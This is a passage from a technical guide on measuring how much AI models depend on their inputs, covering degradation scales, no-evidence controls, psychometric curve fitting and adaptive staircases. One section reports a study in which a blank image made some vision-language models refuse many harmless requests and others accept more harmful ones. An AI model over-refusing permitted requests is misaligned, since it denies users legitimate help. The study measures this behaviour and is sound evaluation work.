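For a passage of text, the simplest measure of degradation is the share of words replaced. The replacements should be nested. The tester puts the words in one random order, then replaces the first 10% at the first level, the first 30% at the next, and so on. If the tester drew new words at each level, the key word might be replaced at 30% but not at 50%, and the model's dependence on the passage would appear to recover.

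Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged 10 to 100% of the words in three kinds of task. Deleting words, or replacing them with function words such as "the", did the most harm. Scrambling the letters inside words did less, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least. They protected the answer from damage because they were studying how models recover. The passages in their reading task therefore still contain the answer at the 100% level, and a tester looking for a dependence threshold has to replace it as well.

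Words are a safer unit than letters for degrading text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and one wrong letter can split a word into several unrelated tokens. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that random letter errors change the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words at the same rate. The size of this effect depends on the model's own set of tokens, a problem similar to image resizing. Across 18 language models, the curves relating damage to change in output differed by about 2% when words were missing and 4.8% when letters were wrong.

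The choice of replacement text matters too. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent that rewrites its text memory every night, with part of the material corrupted. When 40% of the material was random text, the memory from one run held 112 notes marking content as corrupted, although the instructions never mentioned corruption. It held one such note when 40% had altered details. Recall fell only a little with random text, but by 17 points with altered details.

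Replacing evidence with obvious garbage lets a model detect the damage and ignore that part of the input. A plausible false detail does more than remove evidence, because it supports a different answer. Ordinary sentences on another subject are probably the best compromise for a threshold test.

With retrieved documents, the tester can measure degradation by counting the remaining documents that contain the answer. The tester can remove these documents in a fixed order and replace each with one retrieved for another question, which keeps the prompt about the same length. The total number of documents removed is a worse measure because the same answer can appear in several documents. In the memory experiment, when random text replaced some but not all of the conversation turns containing an answer, the agent still answered 79% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% with a clean memory.

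For sound, the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 0 decibels the speech and the noise have equal power, and each step of 10 decibels changes the ratio tenfold. No finite decibel value removes the speech completely, so the scale needs a final level with only noise.

Preprocessing can also remove some of the noise a tester adds. Many speech models convert recordings to 16,000 samples per second, which can carry frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz. If the tester adds white noise to a recording with 48,000 samples per second, the conversion removes the two thirds of the noise power above that limit. The model then receives speech with a signal-to-noise ratio almost 5 decibels higher than the tester intended.

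### A model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is also an input if the tester can edit it before the final answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the main edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the text, or replaced it with rows of dots. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

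Cutting the reasoning short gives a natural scale, the share that remains, but also needs a baseline with no reasoning. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept the first 75, 50 or 25% of the text, and nearly half of the correct answers remained correct at 25%. Some of those problems may have needed no reasoning at all. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) therefore excluded problems that the model could solve immediately. They prefer cutting to corruption because the effect of corrupted text depends on how the model interprets it. After cutting, the tester has to add a phrase that ends the reasoning and prompts the model to answer, and should add the same phrase to the uncut version.

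Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics. They first found the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. Altering 20% of the numbers up to that sentence left 61% of the answers unchanged, while altering 20% of the later numbers left 95% unchanged. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the model still had the intact early reasoning when the later numbers were altered, but had no later reasoning when the early numbers were altered.

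*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) points out that cutting the reasoning short shows whether its beginning is sufficient, while deleting a step from the middle shows whether that step is necessary. If a model works out the same number twice, it may reach the same answer when either calculation is deleted.

The most serious problem is that reasoning often ends by stating the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked solutions to 300 school mathematics problems. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line giving the answer, and by 4 points when Garcia removed only that line. Most of the model's apparent dependence on late reasoning was therefore copying of the stated answer. The effect is much weaker in larger models. A 32-billion-parameter model followed a wrong final line only about 1%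 of the time. A tester should still remove the line, since doing so has no downside.

### Missing, blank, noisy or swapped

The choice of no-evidence control can reverse a result. In the driving tests by de Curtò and colleagues, MiniCPM-V-4.5 chose to slow down on 142 of 144 road images, and to stop whenever the image was grey, noisy or missing. Measured against any of those three controls, the model depends completely on its images. But when it received a road image from a different traffic situation, it chose the same action 98.6% of the time, so it was responding to whether there was a road and hardly at all to what was on the road.

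Another model, SmolVLM, chose the same action for 90% of the images when a grey rectangle replaced them, but for only 10% when the image was missing. A tester would conclude that SmolVLM ignores images if they used only the grey rectangle, or that it relies on them if they only removed the image.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that a blank picture can be far from neutral. They sent 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests, none of which mentioned an image, to 17 open models. They tested some models with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total. They sent each request both alone and with a plain white picture, and used signal detection theory to estimate the refusal threshold, which is how harmful a request has to seem before the model refuses it.

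The white picture clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in ten and looser in seven. Qwen3-VL-2B went from refusing 40.0% of the harmless requests to 74.1%, while one version of LLaVA-1.5 went from refusing 61.8% of the harmful requests to 29.3%. An ordinary photograph had about the same effect. The average size of the shift was 0.42 for the white picture and 0.43 for the photograph, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.97 across settings. Neutral text of the same length as the image did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where the comparison was possible.

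This is strong evidence of a presence effect, but it concerns refusals, so the effect on questions about X-rays may be larger or smaller.

The ranking of the controls also varies between models. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate how concrete a word is from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with people's. For concrete words, Gemma 3 had a typical error of 0.76 with no image, 1.18 with a white one, 1.51 with noise and 1.97 with another word's picture. For Pixtral, the errors were 0.58, 1.08, 0.83 and 1.81, so noise raised its error less than white did. None of the images affected LLaVA 1.5 much.

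Another weakness of noise as a control is that it can preserve traces of the original image. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) replaces each picture with noise that has the same average and spread of each colour, and does not assume that this removes every usable signal. A model could still use such noise to tell a snowfield from a forest. A real image from another item brings evidence of its own, so the tester has to record whether that image supports the same answer as the original, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with their swapped X-rays.

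| Input | What the tester learns from it |
|---|---|
| The same image again | How much the answers vary by chance |
| No image | What the model answers from the question alone |
| Blank image | Whether the presence of an image changes that answer |
| Noise image | Whether the model reacts to texture or colour without a scene |
| Real image from another item | Whether it matters which image the model receives |
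| Paired image with the opposite answer | Whether the decisive content matters |

A test that replaces an image should also measure how often the model repeats its action when it gets the original image twice, a comparison that is easy to forget. When de Curtò and colleagues sent Moonshot's Kimi K3 the same driving image twice, it repeated its action only 21% of the time. It kept its action on 23% of the images when a grey rectangle replaced them, so the changes in its action are not evidence that it depended on the image.

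Some models can't run without an image, so *HumanVQA* (2026) gave those models a grey one and removed the image for the others, which made up most of the models tested. Accuracy without the original images was 49 to 60%. Using two controls is reasonable when there is no alternative, but differences between the two groups of models could come from the difference in controls.

A blank image is the natural last level of a blur scale, because extreme blur makes any picture nearly uniform. If both images of a pair end as the same grey rectangle, the paired dependence at that level has to be zero, apart from chance variation between calls. Leaving the image out altogether is not a level of blur, but the tester still needs that condition to measure the prior.

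## How is a threshold fitted to a model's responses?

Once a tester has a blur scale, they can ask the model the same questions at each level and record its accuracy. This gives a handful of points, such as 78% correct at 4 pixels and 52% at 16, each with a small random error. The psychometric function is a smooth curve fitted to these points, and it also estimates accuracy at the blur widths in between.

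In a guide to fitting data from human observers, Wichmann and Hill (2001) write the curve as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x; α, β)

Here ψ(x) is the probability of a correct answer at level x, and F is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. In human experiments x is usually the strength of a signal, so F rises with x. When x is the amount of blur, F falls instead, from close to 1 for a sharp image towards 0 as the image becomes useless.

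| Parameter | In a human experiment | For a model under test |
|---|---|---|
| γ, the guess rate | Accuracy with no signal | Accuracy at the no-evidence baseline |
| λ, the lapse rate | Error rate with a very strong signal | Error rate with an undamaged input |
| α, the location | Signal strength at which F is partway up | Blur width at which F is partway down |
| β, the shape | How steeply F rises | How steeply F falls |

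"Lapse rate" is a misleading name when the observer is a model. People lapse when they blink or lose attention, and Wichmann and Hill treat a rate above 6% as a sign that something went wrong with the experiment. A model can make errors on sharp images because it misreads them or doesn't know enough, and these errors are often much more common than human lapses. GPT-5.1's error rate on MicroVQA was 38.5% even with the images.

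Papers also define "lapse" differently. *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions* (Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann, 2005) defines it as a trial on which the observer ignores the stimulus and guesses, sometimes correctly. If a model scores 85% with sharp images and 45% with no image, its lapse rate is 15% in the formula above but 27% by this definition.

Those two scores are the basis of an invented example. The questions have four options, so γ = 0.45, λ = 0.15, and the image adds at most 40 points of accuracy. As the blur width σ grows, F falls like this:

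F(σ) = 1/(1 + exp(1.5(log₂σ − 3)))

| Blur width in pixels | F | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 84.6% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 83.1% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 77.7% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 65.0% |
| 16 | 0.18 | 52.3% |
| 32 | 0.05 | 46.9% |
| 64 | 0.01 | 45.4% |

### The guess rate has to be measured

The most important change from human experiments is in the guess rate. *Fitting the psychometric function* (Treutwein and Strasburger, 1999) explains that experimenters usually set it to one over the number of options, which would be 25% here. This is reasonable for a person reporting which of four positions a faint light appeared in, but a model can also use hints in the question and the options.

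For a model, the guess rate therefore has to be the accuracy that the tester measures at the no-evidence baseline, with the same questions and prompt. Treutwein and Strasburger similarly recommend estimating the guess rate for human observers when they prefer some of the options and averaging over the options isn't appropriate.

The baseline also has to be measured at the end of the scale, which for blur is a blank image. The example assumes that accuracy is 45% with either a blank image or no image. If the two scores differ, the tester should use the blank-image score as the curve's floor and report the no-image score separately.

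Balanced yes-or-no pairs are an exception because their floor is known in advance. It is 50% for accuracy and zero for the difference in yes rates, whatever the model's prior.

### Why a threshold needs a tolerance

An S-shaped curve approaches its floor but never reaches it. In the example, no blur width gives an accuracy of exactly 45%, so the formula alone can't say when the model stops using the image. The tester has to choose a tolerance δ and find the blur width at which the image still adds only that much accuracy:

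log₂σ = 3 + ln((0.40 − δ)/δ)/1.5

The dependence threshold is about 20 pixels with a tolerance of 5 points, about 31 with 2 points, and about 44 with 1 point. Each further halving of the tolerance multiplies the threshold by roughly 1.4, so the threshold grows without limit as the tolerance approaches zero. A threshold of 20 pixels is therefore hard to interpret without its tolerance.

Studies of human perception usually report a point near the middle of the curve instead. In the example, the midpoint is 8 pixels, where accuracy is 65% and the image adds 20 points. The midpoint summarizes the curve's location well, but a model at its midpoint is still using the image heavily.

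If the tester had assumed a floor of 25%, with a 5-point tolerance, they would have looked for the blur width at which accuracy falls to 30%. Accuracy never falls below 45%, so they would have found no such width and concluded that the model can still use the image even when it is blurred into a uniform grey rectangle.

Human research has some precedent for an explicit tolerance. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* uses a constant, set to 0.01, to determine where the curve counts as having reached its top or bottom. The constant only helps to define the curve's steepness there, whereas the tolerance in a dependence test determines the result.

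The tolerance also has to suit the measure. For balanced yes-or-no pairs, 5 points of dependence equal only 2.5 points of accuracy. If the image adds less than the tolerance even when it is sharp, there is no threshold to fit. Ahmed and colleagues found that images added 1 point of accuracy on MedXpertQA, so a tester with a 5-point tolerance would count their models as not using those images at any level of blur.

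### Finding the best curve

Fechner's own method was to transform the proportions so that an S-shaped curve became a straight line, and then fit the line. Treutwein and Strasburger trace later improvements that gave more weight to the more precise points. These methods don't work well when the guess or lapse rate is above zero, and most researchers now use *maximum likelihood*. A computer searches for the parameters that make the observed answers most probable, which means maximising

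Σ nᵢ[yᵢ ln ψ(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − ψ(xᵢ))]

where nᵢ is the number of trials at level i and yᵢ is the share of correct answers.

Because this sum uses logarithms, a wrong answer lowers it sharply where the curve predicts almost no errors. One wrong answer lowers the sum by 3.9 if the curve predicts 98% correct, and by 9.2 if it predicts 99.99%.

A single lapse can distort the fitted slope when the experimenter fixes the lapse rate at zero. Wichmann and Hill show this with an invented observer who chooses between two options at six signal strengths, with 50 trials at each. At the strongest signal, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the last one and guesses wrongly. This error cuts the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560. The curve has to end at 100%, so it can only make an error at the strongest signal more probable by becoming shallower overall. When they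 let the lapse rate vary, the slope is 1.062, almost the same as before the blink.

They also ran 672,000 simulated experiments with lapse rates from 0 to 5%. Fixing the lapse rate at zero during fitting made the estimated slope up to 30% too low and shifted the estimated threshold by up to 8% of the range of signals. With more data, the error stayed the same size but the confidence intervals shrank. At 960 trials, the true value was often outside the 95% interval. They recommend letting the lapse rate vary between 0 and 6%.

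That upper limit would be wrong for a model that gets 15% of its sharp images wrong. The next table shows how much a wrong top or floor matters in the blur example. Each row is the best fit to the seven accuracies listed earlier, with equal numbers of questions at each blur width and no chance error.

| Fit | Slope | Midpoint | Within 5 points of the assumed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct floor and top (45% and 85%) | 1.5 | 8 pixels | 20 pixels |
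| Lapse rate fixed at zero (45% and 100%) | 0.7 | 4 pixels | 40 pixels |
| Guess rate fixed at one in four (25% and 85%) | 0.7 | 20 pixels | About 200 pixels |

With the lapse rate at zero, the curve must already be falling at 1 pixel, because accuracy there is only 85%. This makes the curve too shallow, so the midpoint is half of what it should be and the dependence threshold is double. With the floor at 25%, the fitted curve comes within 5 points of that floor only by continuing to fall far beyond the last tested width, where the real accuracy has levelled off. Wichmann and Hill mention in a footnote that a wrong lower bound causes the same kind of distortion in yes-or-no tasks. They could ignore this distortion in their own examples because two-option tasks had a known floor of 50%.

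Letting the lapse rate vary isn't enough if all the inputs are damaged. *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a page about the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, demonstrates this with 3,000 simulated trials. Even with the strongest signal, the simulated observer was right only about 87% of the time. Curves with lapse rates of 0%, 6.6% and 10% fitted the data about equally well, although their midpoints and slopes differed. The page recommends adding "free trials" with a signal so strong that almost any error must be a lapse.

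For a model, the undamaged images serve as free trials that help estimate the lapse rate λ, and the no-evidence trials help estimate the guess rate γ. The tester can include both sets in the fit, with the probability of a correct answer set to 1 − λ for the first and γ for the second, so that the result allows for chance error in both rates. This matters because a baseline from 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is more than a 2-point tolerance.

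If there are too few trials to estimate both ends of the curve separately for every condition, the tester can pool data from some conditions. *Bilateral human laryngeal motor cortex in perceptual decision of lexical tone*, a study of speech perception, estimated both ends from averaged data and then kept them fixed for each block of trials. In a model test, however, pooling the guess rate across question sets would be a mistake because the prior differs so much between them.

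### Logistic, normal or Weibull

The formula leaves the exact shape of F open. For a signal of strength x, the three most common choices are:

- Logistic: F = 1/(1 + exp(−β(x − α)))
- Cumulative normal: F = Φ((x − α)/β), where Φ is the area under the bell curve up to that point, and a larger β makes the curve shallower
- Weibull: F = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β), for x of at least zero

The logistic and cumulative normal look very similar, and both are symmetric around their midpoints. The Weibull is asymmetric and is exactly zero when there is no signal, which makes sense for a quantity like contrast. Its α is the point where F reaches 63%, so fitted values aren't comparable between shapes. Wichmann and Hill used the Weibull because it generally fits contrast data well, while Treutwein and Strasburger used the logistic for convenience.

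There is rarely a theoretical reason to prefer one curve shape over another. Kuss and colleagues note that, in practice, the threshold and slope seldom differ significantly between shapes. But they define the threshold as the curve's midpoint, whereas a dependence threshold lies in the tail, where the shapes differ most.

The blur example shows how much this can matter. All four curves in the table below run from 85% to 45% and have their midpoint at 8 pixels. They are also equally wide, with F falling from 0.9 to 0.1 as the blur grows by a factor of 7.6. The Weibull appears twice because the tester could apply it either to the blur width σ, with F falling as σ grows, or to the sharpness 1/σ, with F rising as the image gets sharper.

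| Shape of F | Within 5 points of the floor | Within 2 points of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic in log₂σ | 20 pixels | 31 pixels |
| Cumulative normal in log₂σ | 20 pixels | 29 pixels |
| Weibull in blur width | 16 pixels | 21 pixels |
| Weibull in sharpness | 24 pixels | 44 pixels |

With a 2-point tolerance, the choice of shape alone can double the threshold. Telling the shapes apart would take a lot of data, because the two Weibull curves differ by only 4 points of accuracy at 21 pixels. A tester should therefore put many of the trials in the tail and report the thresholds from more than one shape. If those thresholds differ greatly, a larger tolerance is probably the only defensible choice.

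### Uncertainty and bad fits

Wichmann and Hill use a *bootstrap* to estimate how uncertain a threshold is. They fit the curve, use it to simulate new answers with the same levels and numbers of trials, and fit a new curve to each simulated data set. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the thresholds form a confidence interval. Their companion paper adds a correction for bias and shows that how reliable the intervals are depends strongly on which levels the experimenter tests. The choice of F can also change the width of the intervals.

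A bootstrap for a dependence threshold has to simulate the baseline and undamaged trials too, or the interval will be too narrow. If the same questions appear at every blur width, the answers at different widths aren't independent, so it is better to resample whole questions from the real data, along with all of their answers.

The main alternative is Bayesian fitting. The tester states in advance how plausible each parameter value is, and the computer combines this with the data to give a range of plausible curves. Kuss and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated two-option experiments with 90 to 900 trials and lapse rates of 5 and 15%. A 90% interval should contain the true threshold 90% of the time. The bootstrap intervals did so 71 to 86% of the time, and the Bayesian ones 90 to 93%.

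This is good evidence for the Bayesian method with small data sets. But both methods were very sensitive to the assumed lapse rate, and Kuss and colleagues adjusted their assumptions to suit the true rates. A tester who measures the lapse rate on undamaged images can rely less on such assumptions.

These intervals are of little use if the curve fits badly. The fit is usually checked with the *deviance*, which is twice the amount by which the fitted curve's log-likelihood falls below that of a model that predicts every observed proportion exactly. With seven blur widths and two free parameters, the deviance should be about 5 if the curve is right, and a standard test rejects the curve if the deviance is above 11. Wichmann and Hill recommend finding the cut-off by simulation instead, because the standard cut-off can be unreliable for small data sets.

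Passing this test is only weak evidence that a fit is right. In the blur example, wrongly fixing the floor at 25% makes the dependence threshold ten times too high, but with 100 questions at each width the deviance would average about 10, so the fit would usually pass. With 500 questions at each width, the deviance would average about 30, and the fit would almost certainly fail.

Comparing the curve with individual points can also reveal a bad fit. If the curve is too high at moderate blur and too low at heavy blur, its floor or shape is probably wrong. Wichmann and Hill also refit the curve leaving out one point at a time, to see whether a single level determines the result. With people, a bad fit can also come from learning or fatigue during the experiment. Separate calls to a fixed model avoid both, although a company could change a commercial model during a test.

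### Curves without a formula

A tester can avoid choosing a shape for the curve. Żychaluk and Foster, in *Model-free estimation of a psychometric function*, use local linear fitting, which estimates the curve at each level from a straight line fitted to the nearby data. This method assumes only that the true curve is smooth. They point out that a formula works well if it is correct but can mislead if it isn't, and that researchers rarely know which formula is correct.

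This is useful for models because mild corruption can raise their accuracy, as Sui and colleagues found, and accuracy on a damaged image can fall below the no-evidence baseline if the damage makes the model favour a wrong answer. The standard formula allows neither, because its curve always falls and stays at or above γ. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* deals with a similar problem in people by adding a version of the logistic that turns downwards at high intensities. This helps only if the tester knows what kind of exception to expect.

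A local fit can't predict responses at levels far from the data. The tester needs trials on both sides of the threshold and has to decide how wide a range counts as nearby. A sensible approach is to fit both kinds of curve and investigate any difference between the thresholds they give.

### From image classifiers to chatbots

Researchers were drawing such curves for machines well before vision-language models became common. In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) tested five neural networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each network and category, they started with the photograph that the network classified correctly with the most confidence. They then damaged it with blur, noise, occlusion or changes in brightness, contrast or sharpness. For each kind of damage, they made 200 increasingly damaged versions of each photograph, or about a million images in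 total.

One study plotted accuracy at each damage level and smoothed it with a moving average over 15 levels instead of fitting a formula. Its summary measure was the area under the curve, which requires no assumption about the curve's shape. The study warns that for damage with no natural maximum, such as blur, the area depends on where the experimenter stops. Adding more levels of extreme blur would lower the same model's area as a share of the maximum.

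The two problems with the ends of the curve hardly arise in this design. A classifier gets no question, so it has no wording to guess from, and with one image per category, a network that always gave the same answer would score exactly 0.1%. Choosing each network's best photographs also minimizes errors on undamaged images. But the curves describe unusually easy images, taken from the networks' own training data.

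The curves still showed effects that a single accuracy figure would hide. In the 1,000-category task, accuracy fell quickly as contrast increased, but reducing contrast had little effect until the objects were very faint. RichardWebster and colleagues also tested up to 24 people, but at only one level for each kind of damage and with five trials per person. The networks and people performed similarly in only two of the 11 comparisons, which is enough to show that they differed but not to compare their thresholds.

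Later studies looked inside the networks. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied tests of basic human vision to the image encoders of 45 models. An image encoder is the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers, and they measured how similar these numbers were for two pictures. Some encoders resembled human vision in how a background pattern hides a faint one, but the other tests showed differences. This kind of test can show that an encoder registers a faint pattern, but not that the pattern changes any of the model's answers.

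### Asking a model whether it sees a pattern

In *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models* (2025), Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues came closer to a human experiment by asking the models directly. They measured the *contrast sensitivity function*, which describes how the faintest pattern an observer can see depends on how fine the pattern is. People are most sensitive to patterns with about 4 to 6 light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field.

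The images were 256 pixels wide, had the same average brightness, and contained random noise filtered so that each image had detail at only one scale. The models answered questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?", and the share of yes answers at each contrast gave a psychometric function. The first version of the study fitted logistic curves to the responses of four open models with up to 7 billion parameters. A later version fitted Weibull curves to those of eight open models. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues published the work in *Neural Networks* in 2026.

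The threshold was the contrast at which the model answered "yes" half the time, and the sensitivity was one divided by this contrast. The Weibull curves had no guess or lapse rate, which assumes that a model never answers "yes" to a flat image and always answers "yes" to a strong pattern. A 50% threshold also mixes sensitivity with a general tendency to answer "yes". *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* avoided this problem with mice by including trials without a flash of light.

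None of the models matched people in both the shape and the height of the curve. A model has no viewing distance, so Hernández-Cámara and colleagues had to assume how wide each image appeared, and the comparison of shapes depends on their choice of 4 degrees. A different width would have shifted every model's curve towards finer or coarser patterns.

They also checked whether the curves predict performance on ordinary photographs. They removed detail of one fineness at a time from pictures in Imagenette, a small classification benchmark, while keeping the total change to the pixels constant. For InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, accuracy fell most when they removed the detail to which the model was most sensitive. Adding noise of that fineness also reduced accuracy the most. This is encouraging because it links a threshold for reporting a pattern to the detail a model uses in another task. But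 they show it for only two models from one family, and they chose those models because their curves had a clear peak.

The most important result for threshold testing concerns the wording of the question. The study used 25 versions: the question above, nine that replaced "pattern" with another term, ten that added an adjective such as "visible" or "detectable", and five that changed the word order. The first version of the study calculated the correlation between each model's curve and the human curve, both for a curve averaged over all the prompts and for each prompt separately.

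| Model | Correlation of the averaged curve | Average correlation of single-prompt curves (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.70 | −0.24 (0.16) |
| BLIP2-7B | 0.20 | 0.22 (0.40) |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | −0.46 | 0.22 (0.32) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | −0.24 (0.24) |

Of the four models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B has the most human-looking curve when averaged over prompts, but its curve with a typical single prompt runs slightly opposite to the human one. The averaged curve may therefore not match the model's behavior under any of the prompts.

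There are two reasons to treat these figures with some caution. For three of the models, the averaged curve is further from the human curve than the single-prompt curves are on average (97.6 compared with 45.7 for Qwen, in units of sensitivity). That is impossible if the averaged curve is a plain average of the single-prompt curves, so the two analyses must have combined the data differently. Each point also came from only ten answers per prompt, which would add some scatter.

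Some of the variation is also reasonable, because the nouns don't mean the same thing. They include "noise", "design", "motif" and "composition", and all of the pictures were filtered noise. A model that sees the picture clearly could say yes to "Is there a noise on the image?" and no to "Is there a motif on the image?". Changing the adjectives or word order is a fairer test of stability. In the later version, some models were highly sensitive to small changes in wording and others were stable.

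A dependence threshold may be less sensitive to the prompt's wording, since "Is there a fracture?" has a clearer meaning than "Is there a pattern?", but it is still specific to the combination of model and prompt. A tester who uses several wordings should measure the baseline and fit the curve separately for each one, then report how much the thresholds vary.

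## Can adaptive staircases find the threshold with fewer queries?

Fitting a curve requires answers at many blur widths, and many of those answers add little information about the threshold. If a model reads images well at a blur of 4 pixels, its answers at 1 and 2 pixels are mostly predictable. Adaptive procedures avoid some of this waste by using the answers so far to choose the next blur width.

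The simplest staircase is the *one-up one-down staircase*. A correct answer makes the next trial one step harder, and a wrong answer makes it one step easier. The name comes from experiments with faint signals, where turning the signal down makes the trial harder. With blur, a harder trial has more blur. Trials tend to get harder while the observer is right more than half of the time and easier when the observer is right less often than that, so the difficulty ends up hovering around the level where the observer is right 50% of the time.

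A *two-down one-up staircase* makes the trials harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after one wrong answer. If the observer's accuracy at a given difficulty is p, the chance of two correct answers in a row is p², so harder and easier steps balance where p² = 0.5, at 70.7% correct. A *three-down one-up staircase* balances where p³ = 0.5, at 79.4%. *Structural Brain Predictors of Visual Attention Gradient Modulated by Trait Anxiety* (2026) used a version of this staircase, with 50 trials per person, to find the contrast at which people were right about 80% of the time.

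Here is a short two-down one-up run on the invented model from the blur example, which scores 85% with sharp images and 45% with no images. Each step doubles or halves the blur width.

| Trials | Blur width | Answers | Next width | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 pixels | Right, right | 4 | No |
| 3–4 | 4 pixels | Right, right | 8 | No |
| 5–6 | 8 pixels | Right, wrong | 4 | Yes, at 8 |
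| 7–8 | 4 pixels | Right, right | 8 | Yes, at 4 |
| 9 | 8 pixels | Wrong | 4 | Yes, at 8 |
| 10–11 | 4 pixels | Right, right | 8 | Yes, at 4 |
| 12–13 | 8 pixels | Right, right | 16 | No |
| 14 | 16 pixels | Wrong | 8 | Yes, at 16 |
| 15 | 8 pixels | Wrong | 4 | No |
| 16–17 | 4 pixels | Right, right | 8 | Yes, at 4 |

A *reversal* is a point where the staircase changes direction, and the usual estimate is the average of the reversals. On the doubling scale, these six average 6.3 pixels. The model's true curve crosses 70.7% at 6.1 pixels, so 17 trials were enough, with some luck. But at 6 pixels the image still adds about 26 points of accuracy, so the 70.7% point is well below the dependence threshold, which is 20 pixels with a 5-point tolerance.

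Unequal steps allow other targets. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, derive the rule from the requirement that the average movement at the target is zero:

(step after a wrong answer) / (step after a correct answer) = p / (1 − p)

A staircase targets 67% correct if the step after a wrong answer is twice as large as the step after a right answer, and 75% if it is three times as large. A tester could choose the ratio to target the no-evidence baseline plus the tolerance, but this works badly because accuracy barely changes with blur near the baseline.

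### QUEST, psi and QUEST+

A staircase sets its next level using only the last few answers, while *QUEST*, a procedure by the vision scientists Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli, uses every answer so far. It starts with a probability for each possible threshold. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by how likely that answer would be if that threshold were the true one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It places the next trial at or near the current best estimate of the threshold.

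Suppose the midpoint of the blur curve is 4, 8 or 16 pixels, each with probability one third, and the tester already knows the slope, floor and top. A correct answer at 8 pixels raises the probability of the 16-pixel midpoint to 40%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 21%. A correct answer at 64 pixels raises it only to 34%, because accuracy there is nearly the same for all three midpoints.

QUEST treats the slope of the curve as known, and a wrong slope biases the threshold. Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, tested 260 people on judging depth from the small differences between the two eyes' images. The width of the curve varied greatly from person to person. In simulations, assuming too steep a curve did more harm than assuming too shallow a one, so they recommend assuming a fairly wide, shallow curve, with a width at the 60th to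 80th percentile of the population. Nobody seems to have measured the distribution of curve widths for vision-language models.

The *psi method* estimates the slope as well. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* that the computer simulates the next trial at every possible level. For each level, it calculates how uncertain the estimates would be after either answer and averages the two results, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then picks the level with the lowest expected uncertainty. With two response options, it mostly tests levels where the observer is right about 70, 75 and 90% of the time.

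*QUEST+* can also estimate the guess and lapse rates, but estimating everything at once can make the results worse. *ALINE* (2025) found that when the goal was to estimate the guess and lapse rates, QUEST+ did worse than a version of psi aimed at those two rates, because most QUEST+ trials were selected to estimate the threshold and slope. A dependence test should therefore measure the no-evidence baseline separately rather than estimate it with QUEST+. Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues also found that a simple relative of QUEST with a well-chosen fixed slope generally did better than five procedures that estimated the slope too.

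### Targeting sensitivity instead of a yes rate

If the task is to say whether a signal is present, a staircase that aims at 50% yes answers gives a low threshold to anyone who says yes freely. Lesmes and colleagues avoid this by aiming at a level of sensitivity instead:

d′ = z(yes rate with the signal) − z(yes rate without it)

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Their threshold is the signal strength at which d′ = 1.

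They simulated one observer with a threshold of 10% contrast and three answering habits, which gave false alarms (a yes with no signal) on 2.5, 10 or 40% of blank trials. At the threshold, this observer says yes 17, 39 or 77% of the time. From their formula, a staircase aimed at 50% yes answers would put the threshold at about 14, 11 or 5% contrast, though the observer's eyesight is the same in each case.

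The *qYN* procedure chooses trials in the same way as psi but tracks probabilities for the threshold, the steepness and the criterion. It often presents the faintest signals to estimate the false-alarm rate. After 25 simulated trials, the typical error was about 26% of the threshold for the two lower false-alarm rates and about 40% for the highest. In an experiment with four people, its thresholds agreed closely with those from hundreds of trials at fixed levels.

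This is probably the best starting point for an adaptive dependence test, but it needs two changes. First, the tester would have to send both images of a pair at each blur width. The method assumes a constant false-alarm rate, but a model's default answer can change with image quality, as Gemma-3-12B's did between noisy and black pictures. Second, the target would have to be lower, because an unbiased observer with a d′ of 1 has yes rates that differ by 38 points, while a tolerance of 5 points corresponds to a d′ of about 0.13.

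### Lapses push the estimate off

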